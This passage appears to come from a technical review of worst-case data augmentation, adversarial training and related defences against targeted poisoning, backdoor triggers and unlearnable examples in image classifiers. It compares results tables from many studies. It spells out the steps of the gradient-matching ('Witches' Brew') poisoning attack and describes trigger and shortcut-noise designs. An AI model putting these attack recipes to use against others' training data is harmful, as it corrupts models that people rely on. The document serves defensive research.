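They fitted curves of accuracy against dataset size to work out how many more real images a network trained without augmentation would need to do equally well. With 50,000 real images, TrivialAug, a varied mix of random alterations, improved accuracy as much as adding about 100,000 more would. Its benefit then fell quickly as the dataset grew, while horizontal flips kept helping up to about 350,000 images.

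Augmentation teaches a network invariance, such as giving an image and its mirror image the same label, but this does not seem to be its only benefit. Geiping and colleagues tested several networks with that symmetry built in. Without augmentation, these networks did worse than augmented ones on small and medium datasets and matched them on large ones. In another test, the classes consisted of rotated versions of ten photographs. Training on random crops greatly improved accuracy on new rotations, although no rotation can produce a crop.

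Random augmentation made the weight updates noisier late in training, and the networks with the noisiest late updates ended in flatter regions of the loss. Like the sharpness measured by Feng and Paudice, this flatness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not the decision boundary.

All three are serious rival explanations when the gain is in clean accuracy. MaxUp's comparisons only partly control for them, because the baseline trains on one altered copy of each example, while MaxUp chooses among several copies altered in the same way. The three explanations are much less convincing for robustness to pixel attacks. Training on random pixel changes also supplies varied data and gradient noise, but it left robust accuracy at zero in *PRBench*. Extra data probably does matter when the training is adversarial. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed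 77 papers and concluded that a robust model needs more training examples than one that is merely accurate, which would help to explain why augmentation reduces robust overfitting.

For rotations and shifts, at least, stronger random augmentation does not replace the search for the worst copy. A control is needed because the worst copy will often be the most heavily altered, so choosing it could help just by making the augmentation stronger. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on random rotations of up to 40 degrees instead of 30, with larger shifts as well, and tested them on the original range. On CIFAR-10, the wider range raised accuracy under the grid attack from 58.9% to 61.7%, while worst-of-ten training on the original range reached 69.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 33.9% with the wider range and 52.8% with worst-of-ten training. MaxUp's trials with cutout and CutMix have no comparable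 control.

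## Tests against backdoors and targeted poisoning

Unlike an adversarial example, poisoned training data change the decision boundary. If worst-case augmentation favours smooth boundaries, it might prevent the boundary from taking the shape the attacker needs. The experiments give this idea mixed support, since some forms of worst-case augmentation stop nearly every attack while others make a backdoor more reliable. None of the studies below measured the decision boundary of a poisoned network.

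### Poison aimed at a single image

Most tests of targeted poisoning use an attack called gradient matching, or Witches' Brew. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph of a deer as a truck. The attacker may change 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images) by up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the usual budget for adversarial examples, and must leave the labels alone. The attack has four steps:

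1. Train a substitute for the victim's network.
2. Calculate which way to move the substitute's weights so that it labels the deer a truck.
3. Adjust the pixels of 500 genuine truck photographs until training on them would move the weights in nearly the same direction.
4. Put the altered trucks into the training set and wait for the victim to train on it.

If Borgnia and colleagues are right that the attack creates a small pocket classified as "truck" around the deer, a training method that removes such pockets would defeat it. The disc example gives this some theoretical support. The penalty there removed a pocket once the budget exceeded the pocket's radius, but only because training examples of the surrounding class lay within reach of the pocket's edge.

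The attack may not need a pocket, because poisoning could instead move an existing boundary slightly, past the deer image. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured, the nearest boundary was typically only about 0.1 from a test image, though it was not necessarily the boundary with the class an attacker would want. If the attack works this way, a defence would have to keep the boundary far from the image, and removing pockets would not help.

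### The worst of four cutouts

To test augmentation against gradient matching, Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Each run had a random target image, a random wrong label and a network trained from scratch. They tested an attacker who did not know about the defence, and an adaptive attacker who trained the substitute network with the same augmentation as the victim. The table also includes differentially private training, which clips the weight updates and adds noise to them.

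| Defence | Poison success, unaware attacker | Poison success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp, worst of four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Private training, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
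| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

MaxUp was the best defence against the adaptive attacker and did far better than plain cutout. The comparison with cutout matters most because the two methods differ only in that MaxUp selects the worst copy.

The figures are rough because each is supposedly an average over only 20 runs. A figure of 5% therefore means one success, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25%, and four successes give an interval of about 6% to 44%. Some of the figures cannot come from exactly 20 runs of one target each. For example, the unrounded value for cutout under adaptive attack is 81.25%, or 13 out of 16. Even so, the gap between MaxUp and plain cutout is too large to be chance.

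The paper's title says the defence has no accuracy trade-off, which is nearly true of cutout, CutMix and two-image mixup. But MaxUp lowered clean accuracy by six points, increasing errors by 76%. MaxUp had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Gong and colleagues.

This loss suggests another explanation for the result. A network that fits all of its training data less closely will also fit the poison less closely, whatever the shape of its boundary. The three defences that cut the unaware attacker's success to 5% or less were also the three with the lowest clean accuracy. Borgnia and colleagues credited the hidden gradient penalty, but they did not measure the input gradient or the boundary. They had no control network that was trained without worst-case selection and had equally low accuracy.

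### CutMix and trigger patches

The same paper tests backdoors, but only with mixup and CutMix, so it has no evidence on MaxUp as a backdoor defence. The trigger was a patch of 4 × 4 pixels on training images from one class, with the labels left correct. The first tests averaged only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated them with 20:

| Augmentation | Success, 10% of the class patched | Success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched |
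|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When every image in the class has a patch, an ordinary network can learn the patch and ignore everything else. It then fails on clean images from that class, which would explain a loss of almost ten points when there are ten classes. CutMix often cuts the patch apart or leaves it out of the mixed image, so the network has to learn what the class looks like. Mixup leaves a faint copy of the whole patch in the mixed image, which the network can still use.

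This explanation accounts for the results without smoothness, and it fits the difference between the two methods better than smoothness does. Borgnia and colleagues had expected mixup to remove small pockets because it trains the network to change its output gradually between examples. But mixup gave no protection when the whole class carried the patch.

### Noise and the influence of one example

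*DP-InstaHide* offers a different theory of why augmentation stops poison, based on differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private if removing one example from its input hardly changes the probability of any output. Formally, for any set of outputs U and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example,

P[output from D is in U] ≤ e^τ · P[output from D′ is in U]

where τ is the privacy loss. If no single example can change the result much, a few poisoned ones can't either. An earlier theorem by Ma and colleagues makes this precise. If the attack would fail with probability J on clean data, then after the attacker changes l examples it still fails with probability at least e^(−lτ) · J. For an attacker with 500 images to fail at least half the time, τ must be no more than about 0.0014.

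The method averages k training images and their labels, then adds random noise of scale σ from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For T mixed examples, Borgnia and colleagues prove that

τ ≤ T / (kσ)

so by this bound, mixing four images gives a guarantee four times as strong as noise alone. The theorem assumes that no two images differ by more than 1 when one adds up the differences over all pixel values. Two CIFAR-10 images can differ by up to 3,072, so the noise must shrink by that factor too. With four images, 50,000 mixtures and noise of 16/255 per pixel value, the bound on τ is about 600 million, and the exact formula in the theorem is hardly better. The guarantee is therefore worthless at noise levels that leave the images recognisable.

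In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. Adding noise of 16/255 to MaxUp stopped the adaptive gradient-matching attack completely, although the privacy theorem does not cover MaxUp. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the gap to differential privacy protecting against the worst possible attacker. But Bishop showed that random noise also adds a gradient penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from reduced influence and how much from smoothing.

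Mixing helps on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. In ten ImageNet trials, the gradient matching attack succeeded 90% of the time without mixing, 50% with pairs of images and 30% with groups of four. Text may be harder to protect, since a 2026 method for poisoning language models worked despite paraphrasing and other data-level defences.

### Simulated poison during training

Cutout and noise are general-purpose alterations. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, instead trained networks on poison that they made themselves. For each small batch of training images, the procedure is:

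1. Put each image at random into a "poison" group, with probability 0.75, or a "target" group.
2. Choose as the wrong label for the targets whichever label is most common in the poison group.
3. Run five steps of gradient matching against the current network, altering the poison group so that training on it would make the network mislabel the targets.
4. Put the groups back together with their correct labels and update the weights.

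The network is therefore trained on both the poison and its target images, all correctly labelled. A real attacker has to use a substitute network, usually for 250 steps, whereas the defender can attack the network being trained and needs fewer steps.

The simulated poison is the change to an image that would most harm the classification of other images, whereas adversarial training uses the change that most raises the image's own loss. The first-order expansion behind the gradient penalty therefore does not describe the simulated poison.

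In 20 trials with networks trained from scratch, the defence cut the success of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, even though the attacker trained the substitute with the same defence. If the true success rate were 14%, the attack would still fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. The defence also worked against attacks it had not trained on. It reduced the success of MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of the victim's training, from 69.5% to 10%.

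Geiping and colleagues compared several defences against Bullseye Polytope when the victim retrains only the last layer of a network. This attack surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space, the space of activations just before the last layer.

| Defence | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Random noise | 90% | 90.5% |
| Simulated poison | 10% | 88.6% |
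| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Filtering by activation clusters | 0% | 91.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped almost every attack without any simulated poison, while random noise hardly helped. This is some of the better evidence that worst-case training in pixel space protects against targeted poisoning, although it reduced accuracy severely. Filtering did even better, but this attack is easy to filter because the poisoned images cluster together. Geiping and colleagues found that filters protected much less well than training with simulated poison against gradient matching when models were trained from scratch.

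Plots of the feature space suggest how the simulated poison works. In an undefended network, the poisoned images clustered around the target and kept their own label, so the network gave the target that label too. In the defended network, the poisoned images no longer clustered there, and the network assigned any that still landed near the target to the target's true class, despite their training labels. This would be expected if the network could no longer form erratic pockets, but the plots are two-dimensional projections of features and do not show distances or curvature in pixel space.

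Much of the protection comes from the learned features. When Geiping and colleagues trained the base network with the defence and then retrained the last layer on poisoned data without the defence, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

### An optimised patch against random ones

Geiping and colleagues also tried their method against backdoor patches, and here the worst case did badly. They put a 4 × 4 trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The trigger was either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo. The defences added other patches to the images during training, and the table gives the backdoor's success afterwards:

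| Patches added in training | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Optimised worst-case patch | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Random noise patch | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Larger random noise patch | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Patch from another training image | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Optimising the patch increased training time from about 20 minutes to six hours and gave almost no protection. The checkerboard result is uncertain, with a standard error of 12 points, but for the logo the gap between optimised and image patches is more than seven times its standard error.

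The optimised patch was not the best defence, though it should have been if worst-case augmentation worked simply by adding a penalty that grows with the difficulty of the altered copy. The two kinds of random patch involve no maximum, so they lack the first-order penalty that MaxUp is supposed to provide. Protection seems to depend on whether the training patches resemble the trigger. Noise patches protected much better against the noisy trigger than against the logo, while pieces of real photographs worked against both. The image-patch defence is equivalent to CutMix, so this result agrees with the earlier backdoor tests.

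The worst-case account could still be right, because the optimiser may not have found the true worst patch. Geiping and colleagues describe this search as difficult, and gradient search also failed for rotations. A network that resisted every possible patch would have to ignore the trigger. The experiment therefore did not test the ideal method, but it shows that a more adversarial patch can be a worse defence in practice.

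### Triggers that survive adversarial training

Adversarial training can also make a backdoor stronger. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put small stickers on 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. They trained networks with and without an ℓ∞ adversary, and also tried a Lipschitz penalty, which limits how fast the class scores can change with the input.

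| Dataset | Ordinary training | Lipschitz penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 5.7% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 75.6% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | – | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor that used a single altered pixel succeeded 69.8% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training. Training for certified robustness had the same effect. The penalty is the closest to a direct test of smoothing, but its results were mixed. The penalised networks had zero robust accuracy, so the penalty may have been too weak to have any smoothing effect.

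Weng and colleagues explain the effect by the features each network uses. An ℓ∞ adversary can erase faint patterns, so an adversarially trained network relies on strong ones. A visible sticker is a strong pattern that always comes with the same label. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020), this explanation frames the finding more clearly than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness does.

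The single-example rule from Feng and Paudice, which weights each feature by how far its size exceeds ε, shows how this could happen in a linear classifier. Suppose a natural feature has a size of 10 brightness levels and the trigger has a size of 100. Ordinary training gives the trigger ten times the weight of the natural feature. With ε = 8, the sizes exceed ε by 2 and 92, so the trigger gets 46 times the weight. The linear boundary is flat in both cases, so smoothness doesn't protect against a feature that the adversary can't remove.

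Adversarial training made some other defences less effective and at least one more effective. Two methods that detect poisoned images from the network's activations found fewer of them in adversarially trained networks. But a method that reconstructs the trigger from the trained network, then trains the network to ignore it, worked better. On ImageNet, a complex watermark backdoor still succeeded 4.0% of the time after this defence was applied to an adversarially trained network, compared with 39.8% for an ordinarily trained one, although the ordinary network had faced a stronger version of the attack that used mislabelled images.

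### Choosing alterations that break the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that adversarial training's effect on backdoors depends on the type and size of the training alterations. They confirmed that ℓ∞ training strengthens patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 12/255. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, which the linear rule does not predict, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

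Spatial adversarial training was much more effective than ℓ∞ training against patches. It shifts pixels to nearby positions instead of changing their brightness, which badly distorts a small patch. It cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, with about 85% clean accuracy. When the trigger was blended faintly into the whole image, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 removed the backdoor, but spatial training could not.

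Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) had compared worst-case alterations with random ones of the same type in an earlier version of the paper. They chose networks with similar clean accuracy, the kind of control that is missing from the MaxUp experiment:

| Trigger | Training alterations | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Worst-case pixel shifts | 84.2% | 3.0% |
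| Patch | Random pixel shifts | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended image | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended image | Worst-case ℓ∞ change | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended image | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

At equal accuracy, worst-case alterations worked far better than random ones, the opposite of what Geiping and colleagues found in their patch test. A likely reason is that gradient search works well for small pixel changes and smooth shifts but poorly for patches. These results are good evidence that choosing the worst case helps when the search is effective and the alterations can damage the trigger. They do not show that it helps by smoothing the boundary, since distorting the trigger during training could be enough.

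Defenders usually don't know what trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods, applying worst-case pixel shifts and then a worst-case ℓ∞ change to each image. In the 2022 version, this cut the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 backdoors from 97% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. They also designed an adaptive attack, which succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of security because the same attack succeeded at most 49% of the time against an undefended network, and Gao and colleagues suspect their optimiser could not solve the attacker's problem.

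*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives conditions under which adversarial training must work. It assumes that the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and labels them as the target class, and that the defender's adversary can add the same trigger. A robust classifier should label an image of a 3 as 3 with or without the trigger, which conflicts with poisoned data that label triggered 3s as, for example, 0. With enough data, and if training can minimise the worst-case error, either the classifier resists the backdoor or its worst-case training error stays high and exposes the poison.

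They tested this on MNIST with a faint "X" as the trigger and a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale. The backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training and at most 6% of the time after adversarial training, even with 30% of the data poisoned. With 0 as the target label, the worst-case training error was 9% on clean data, 13% with 5% of the data poisoned, and 41% with 30% poisoned. A defender with no clean dataset for comparison could easily overlook the increase to 13%.

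Weng and colleagues got the opposite result with the same dataset and budget. They put their stickers on correctly labelled images, so the data contained no contradiction. A visible sticker probably also changes pixels by more than the adversary's limit of 0.3. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither establishes what adversarial training does to backdoors in general.

Manoj and Blum's theory also supports part of the pocket hypothesis. They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the family of classifiers has spare capacity, meaning it can fit arbitrary labels on inputs outside the real data without changing its behaviour on the real data. For example, if the inputs are points on a line, the true labels change s times, and the classifier can change its label up to d times, then it has room for at least (d − s)/2 pockets, rounded down, because each pocket needs a boundary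 on either side. Limiting the number of boundaries could therefore prevent the attack. A gradient penalty doesn't limit that number, because a classifier can have many boundaries with gentle slopes.

### Poison and input curvature

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied the link between poison and smoothness directly, both in theory and in trained networks. The theory uses kernel ridge regression, a standard model of very wide networks that predicts an input's score from its similarity to each training example. Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical examples at a point ζ with the wrong label y. The score at a triggered input x₀ then shifts by

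Δf = k₀ · y · m / (nλ + k_ζ · m)

where k₀ is the similarity between x₀ and ζ, k_ζ is the similarity of ζ to itself, n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the model's ordinary regularisation. The shift grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off.

The poison also adds a slope at x₀, and the square of that slope appears as a spike in the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. For a Gaussian similarity with length scale ℓ, the spike is

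(r² / ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

where r is the distance from x₀ to ζ. Doubling the poison's effect therefore quadruples the spike. But if the triggered input lies very close to the poison, r is almost zero and the spike vanishes while the poison keeps its full effect. With ℓ = 1 and Δf = 1, for example, the spike is 1 at a distance of 1 but only 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01. The poison raises a hill in the score, and the ground at the top of a hill is level.

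A backdoor can therefore work even where the input gradient is small, so a small gradient does not prove that an input is safe. However, the loss's curvature includes both the squared slope and (f − y) times the curvature of the score. At the top of the hill, this second term is zero only if the score equals the label used in the loss, so a defender who used the true label might still detect the backdoor.

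Granziol also proves that a penalty on the squared input gradient reduces the model's capacity to fit data and raises its training error, so the trade-off between safety and accuracy is unavoidable in the kernel model. Granziol shows that the penalty acts like a longer length scale ℓ. Hidden poison requires r to be much smaller than ℓ, and lengthening ℓ makes that condition easier to meet, so Granziol's conclusion that the penalty makes poison harder to hide is less convincing.

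The experiments used a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a small L-shaped trigger. As the share of poisoned data grew, the attack began to succeed before the trigger became visible in the main direction of the loss's curvature. Standard augmentation did not stop the backdoor by itself but helped when combined with the gradient penalty. The table gives results for both together, with 2% of the data poisoned:

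| Penalty strength | 90 epochs: accuracy | 90 epochs: backdoor success | 450 epochs: accuracy | 450 epochs: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty almost removed the backdoor after 90 epochs, but accuracy was nearly six points lower than with the weakest. This is the most direct evidence that an explicit gradient penalty can stop poisoning. With longer training, however, the network regained four points of accuracy and the backdoor returned. Its final accuracy and backdoor success were almost the same as those of the network with the middle penalty after 90 epochs. Longer training had therefore undone the protection without improving the trade-off between accuracy and backdoor success, although it did improve that trade-off slightly with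 the middle penalty. Granziol's conclusion that the combined defence produces networks "immune to data poisoning" is therefore too strong.

The same could be true of MaxUp. In the gradient-matching experiments in *DP-InstaHide*, training lasted only 40 epochs, and the MaxUp network was still six points less accurate than the undefended one. Training it until it caught up would show whether the protection comes from the boundary or from an incomplete fit to the data.

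## Tests against data altered to spoil training

Unlike backdoors and targeted poisoning, unlearnable examples lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images in general. Some forms of worst-case augmentation restore most of the lost accuracy, but they seem to do so by destroying a misleading pattern in the data, which need not make the boundary smoother.

### Easy patterns in place of real features

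*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise, a common method. The owner of the data trains a network while adjusting each image's pixels, within a small limit, to make the training loss as low as possible. A network later trained on these images soon reaches a low loss from the noise alone, so further training does little to teach it what the objects in the images look like.

Cruder noise can also spoil training. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) gave every CIFAR-10 image in a class the same random pattern, which moved each pixel value up or down by 8/255. A linear classifier built from the ten patterns alone correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned training images, while the best linear classifier they could train on clean images correctly classified only 46.5% of those images. A network trained on data with such patterns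 correctly classified 100% of held-out poisoned images but only 10.5% of clean ones, about the rate expected from guessing.

The boundary separates the patterns from one another rather than carving out a small pocket around a target, and clean images, which have no pattern, can fall almost anywhere. The boundary can even be flat, and then smoothing has nothing to remove. The attack also needs far more poisoned data. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, found the effect negligible when less than 40% of the training set was poisoned. When they poisoned every truck image and no others, the network classified only 40 of 1,000 clean truck images correctly and labelled 674 as cars.

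The easy pattern, or shortcut, does not have to be linear, as a counterexample in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets* (2023) shows. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that some poisons affect only certain networks. Autoregressive noise, in which each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.5% to 17.4%, but a three-layer fully connected network stayed at 62% with or without the noise.

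Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose a different explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The more damage a poison did, the more it tended to reduce the mutual information between a network's features for clean and poisoned images (rank correlation 0.78). This is compatible with the shortcut explanation, because a network that relies on the noise will compute features that depend little on the clean image.

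### An upper bound on the clean loss

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave a short argument for adversarial training as a defence. Suppose the attacker moved each training image x to a new point x̂ at most ε away and left the label correct. The clean image then lies inside the ball of radius ε around x̂, so the worst loss in that ball is at least as high as the loss on the clean image:

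L(x) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x̂ + δ)

Averaging over the data gives

clean risk ≤ adversarial risk on the poisoned data

Adversarial training with budget ε therefore minimises an upper bound on the clean risk, even though the defender never sees a clean image. The argument does not use gradients or smoothness, but it assumes that the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, that both budgets use the same norm, and that the gradient search finds the true worst case. Good accuracy on new images also requires the network to generalise.

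The bound can also be loose. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the PGD network in *PRBench* had 49% robust accuracy on test images. If a network had the same robust accuracy on poisoned images, the theorem would guarantee only 49% clean accuracy.

The defence did much better than that in experiments. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with poison and training budgets of 8/255. The table shows clean test accuracy, from one run per figure, for three of their six poisons: noise that pushes each image towards a wrong class, noise that makes the correct class easier to predict, and one random pattern per class.

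| Training method | Clean data | Wrong-class noise | Correct-class noise | Random class patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 15.7% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Random noise added | 94.3% | 17.3% | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| PGD | 85.2% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 84.6% |

With PGD, training on poisoned data gave about the same accuracy as training on clean data. Nearly all the remaining gap to 94.6% comes from the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes.

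The defender's budget could sometimes be smaller than the attacker's. Against poison of Euclidean length 0.5, the best training budgets ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the poison. A larger budget slightly reduced accuracy.

Tao and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which the defence works without smoothing the boundary. The model has two classes, one strong feature whose average is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 30,000 weak features with averages of ±0.01. Each feature has noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier combines all the features and is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 per feature can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average, and the best classifier for the poisoned data is then right on only 15.9% of clean data. Adversarial training with the same budget gives the weak features no weight and raises accuracy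 on clean data to 84.1%. All three boundaries are flat, so the recovery comes entirely from a change in which features the classifier uses.

### Poisons that withstand adversarial training

An attacker can respond with a shortcut too strong for the training adversary to erase. Zhu, Yu and Gao prove that if noise of size ε is enough to make a dataset linearly separable, then noise of size ε + η can keep it separable under adversarial training with budget η. The extra η offsets whatever the training adversary removes. Noise of size 8/255 is nearly enough to make CIFAR-10 linearly separable, so this result would explain an earlier finding that adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 fails against poison of size 16/255.

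They also prove that a poison budget four times the training budget suffices when the data have enough dimensions. For CIFAR-10, however, the theorem applies only to training budgets of at least 48/255, which are larger than those used in practice. The corresponding poison of 193/255 would be plainly visible.

The 2026 tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues give the most detailed results by training budget. All the poisons in the table have a budget of 8/255, and the figures are clean CIFAR-10 accuracies for a ResNet-18. REM and SEM are versions of error-minimising noise designed to survive adversarial training. EntF gives images from different classes similar features. MI-UE, the paper's new method, makes the features of images in the same class nearly identical.

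| Training data | Ordinary training | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| REM | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| SEM | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| EntF | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

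Adversarial training with half the poison's budget was enough to defend against ordinary error-minimising noise. The REM and SEM poisons still worked when the training budget was exactly half of theirs, although according to the paper's text they work only below half. They failed at three quarters. EntF did little harm to ordinary training but lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by 9 to 12 points at every training budget. A defender who trains adversarially as a precaution could therefore do worse against EntF than one who does not.

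MI-UE lowered accuracy by 14.5 points even when the training budget equalled the attacker's, so matching that budget is not enough to recover the accuracy of adversarial training on clean data. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the adversarial loss on the poisoned data can stay high, which weakens the theorem's guarantee.

Zhu, Yu and Gao found that, without other augmentation, accuracy rose abruptly when the budget for adversarial training reached about half the poison's. Against error-minimising noise of 8/255, adversarial training reached 10% accuracy with a budget of 2/255, 19% with 3/255 and 70% with 4/255. Accuracy peaked at 77% with 6/255 and then declined. One would expect such a jump if the shortcut stopped being the easiest thing to learn once the adversary could erase enough of it.

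### The worst of five augmentations

UEraser, the method in *Learning the Unlearnable*, is close to MaxUp but uses much stronger alterations. It makes each copy in three steps: cloud-like changes in brightness and contrast, a random swap of the colour channels, and TrivialAugment. For the first 50 of 200 epochs, the network trains on whichever of five copies has the highest loss. After that it trains on one random copy. Qin and colleagues also tested a "Lite" version with one copy throughout, which is ordinary augmentation with the same alterations.

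| CIFAR-10 poison | Ordinary training | One copy (Lite) | Worst of five | Adversarial training, half the poison's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 21.2% | 90.8% | 93.4% | 86.2% |
| REM | 33.1% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 49.2% |
| Correct-class noise | 72.1% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 15.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 80.2% |
| Autoregressive | 12.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 81.3% |

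UEraser recovered most of the lost accuracy, but choosing the worst copy contributed little. The full method raised accuracy by an average of 59 points over ordinary training, and the Lite version, which uses a single random copy, raised it by 57. Training on a single random copy adds no first-order gradient penalty, so the penalty in the MaxUp theorem cannot explain most of the recovery.

Selection mattered more when it continued throughout training. On data with linearly separable patterns, 200 epochs of worst-of-five training reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for one copy. On data with error-minimising noise, the same change gained only 1.3 points.

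The comparison on REM understates how well adversarial training can work, because it used half the poison's budget, a level at which REM is still effective. At the full budget, adversarial training reached 86.0% in the 2026 tests, which would reduce UEraser's advantage from 42 points to about five.

The results on other datasets were similar. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 13.2% after ordinary training, 70.0% with one copy and 71.1% with the worst of five, against 74.8% for ordinary training on clean data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the corresponding figures were 10.6%, 88.7%, 91.2% and 96.1%. On a shrunken 100-class subset of ImageNet with linearly separable patterns, the worst of five did slightly worse than one copy, 63.9% against 65.1%.

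Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of alterations. Cutout, which Borgnia and colleagues used with MaxUp against targeted poisoning, left accuracy at 19.3% on error-minimising noise. TrivialAugment alone raised it to 48.8%, and adding the colour swap raised it to 69.2%. Accuracy reached 90.8% only with all three steps.

UEraser lowers accuracy on clean data by about one point, whereas adversarial training at 8/255 lowers it by nine. But training with UEraser takes longer than normal training. Qin and colleagues needed more than 150 epochs for the Lite version to converge on CIFAR-10, compared with about 60 for normal training. Using five copies of each image in the first 50 epochs also doubles the forward passes per image, from 200 to 400.

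UEraser did worse in later tests. Its accuracy against REM was 91.0% in the original paper, 78.4% in tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao, and 69.6% in tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues. It reached 67.1% against MI-UE and 47.5% against a poison made of adversarial noise.

Qin and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that applied some or all of UEraser's three alterations while generating error-minimising noise. Training with UEraser still reached at least 89% accuracy. But the attack that used all three alterations was weak, since ordinary training on its data reached 44%, about twice the accuracy on the original poison. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a poison designed to survive augmentation. When half the CIFAR-10 classes were poisoned this way, a network trained with augmentation recognised 7.4% of clean images from the poisoned classes, compared with 26.2% when the poison was error-minimising noise.

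### Learning which alterations to use

UEraser's designers chose its alterations by hand. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, instead use gradients to learn a policy from up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes:

1. Train a substitute network on the poisoned data until it depends on the shortcut.
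2. Freeze that network and adjust the mix and strength of the operations to raise its loss, with penalties for changing the image too much.
3. Train a new network with the learned policy, keeping the highest-loss copy of each image for the first 50 epochs and using one copy afterwards.

The control uses random operations instead of the learned policy. The table gives clean CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18. All three methods use the same training schedule.

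| Poison | Policy learned on | Learned policy | Random operations | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | Same poison | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| NTGA | Same poison | 85.9% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| NTGA | Error-minimising | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Autoregressive | Error-minimising | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |
| Deep Confuse | Error-minimising | 70.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |

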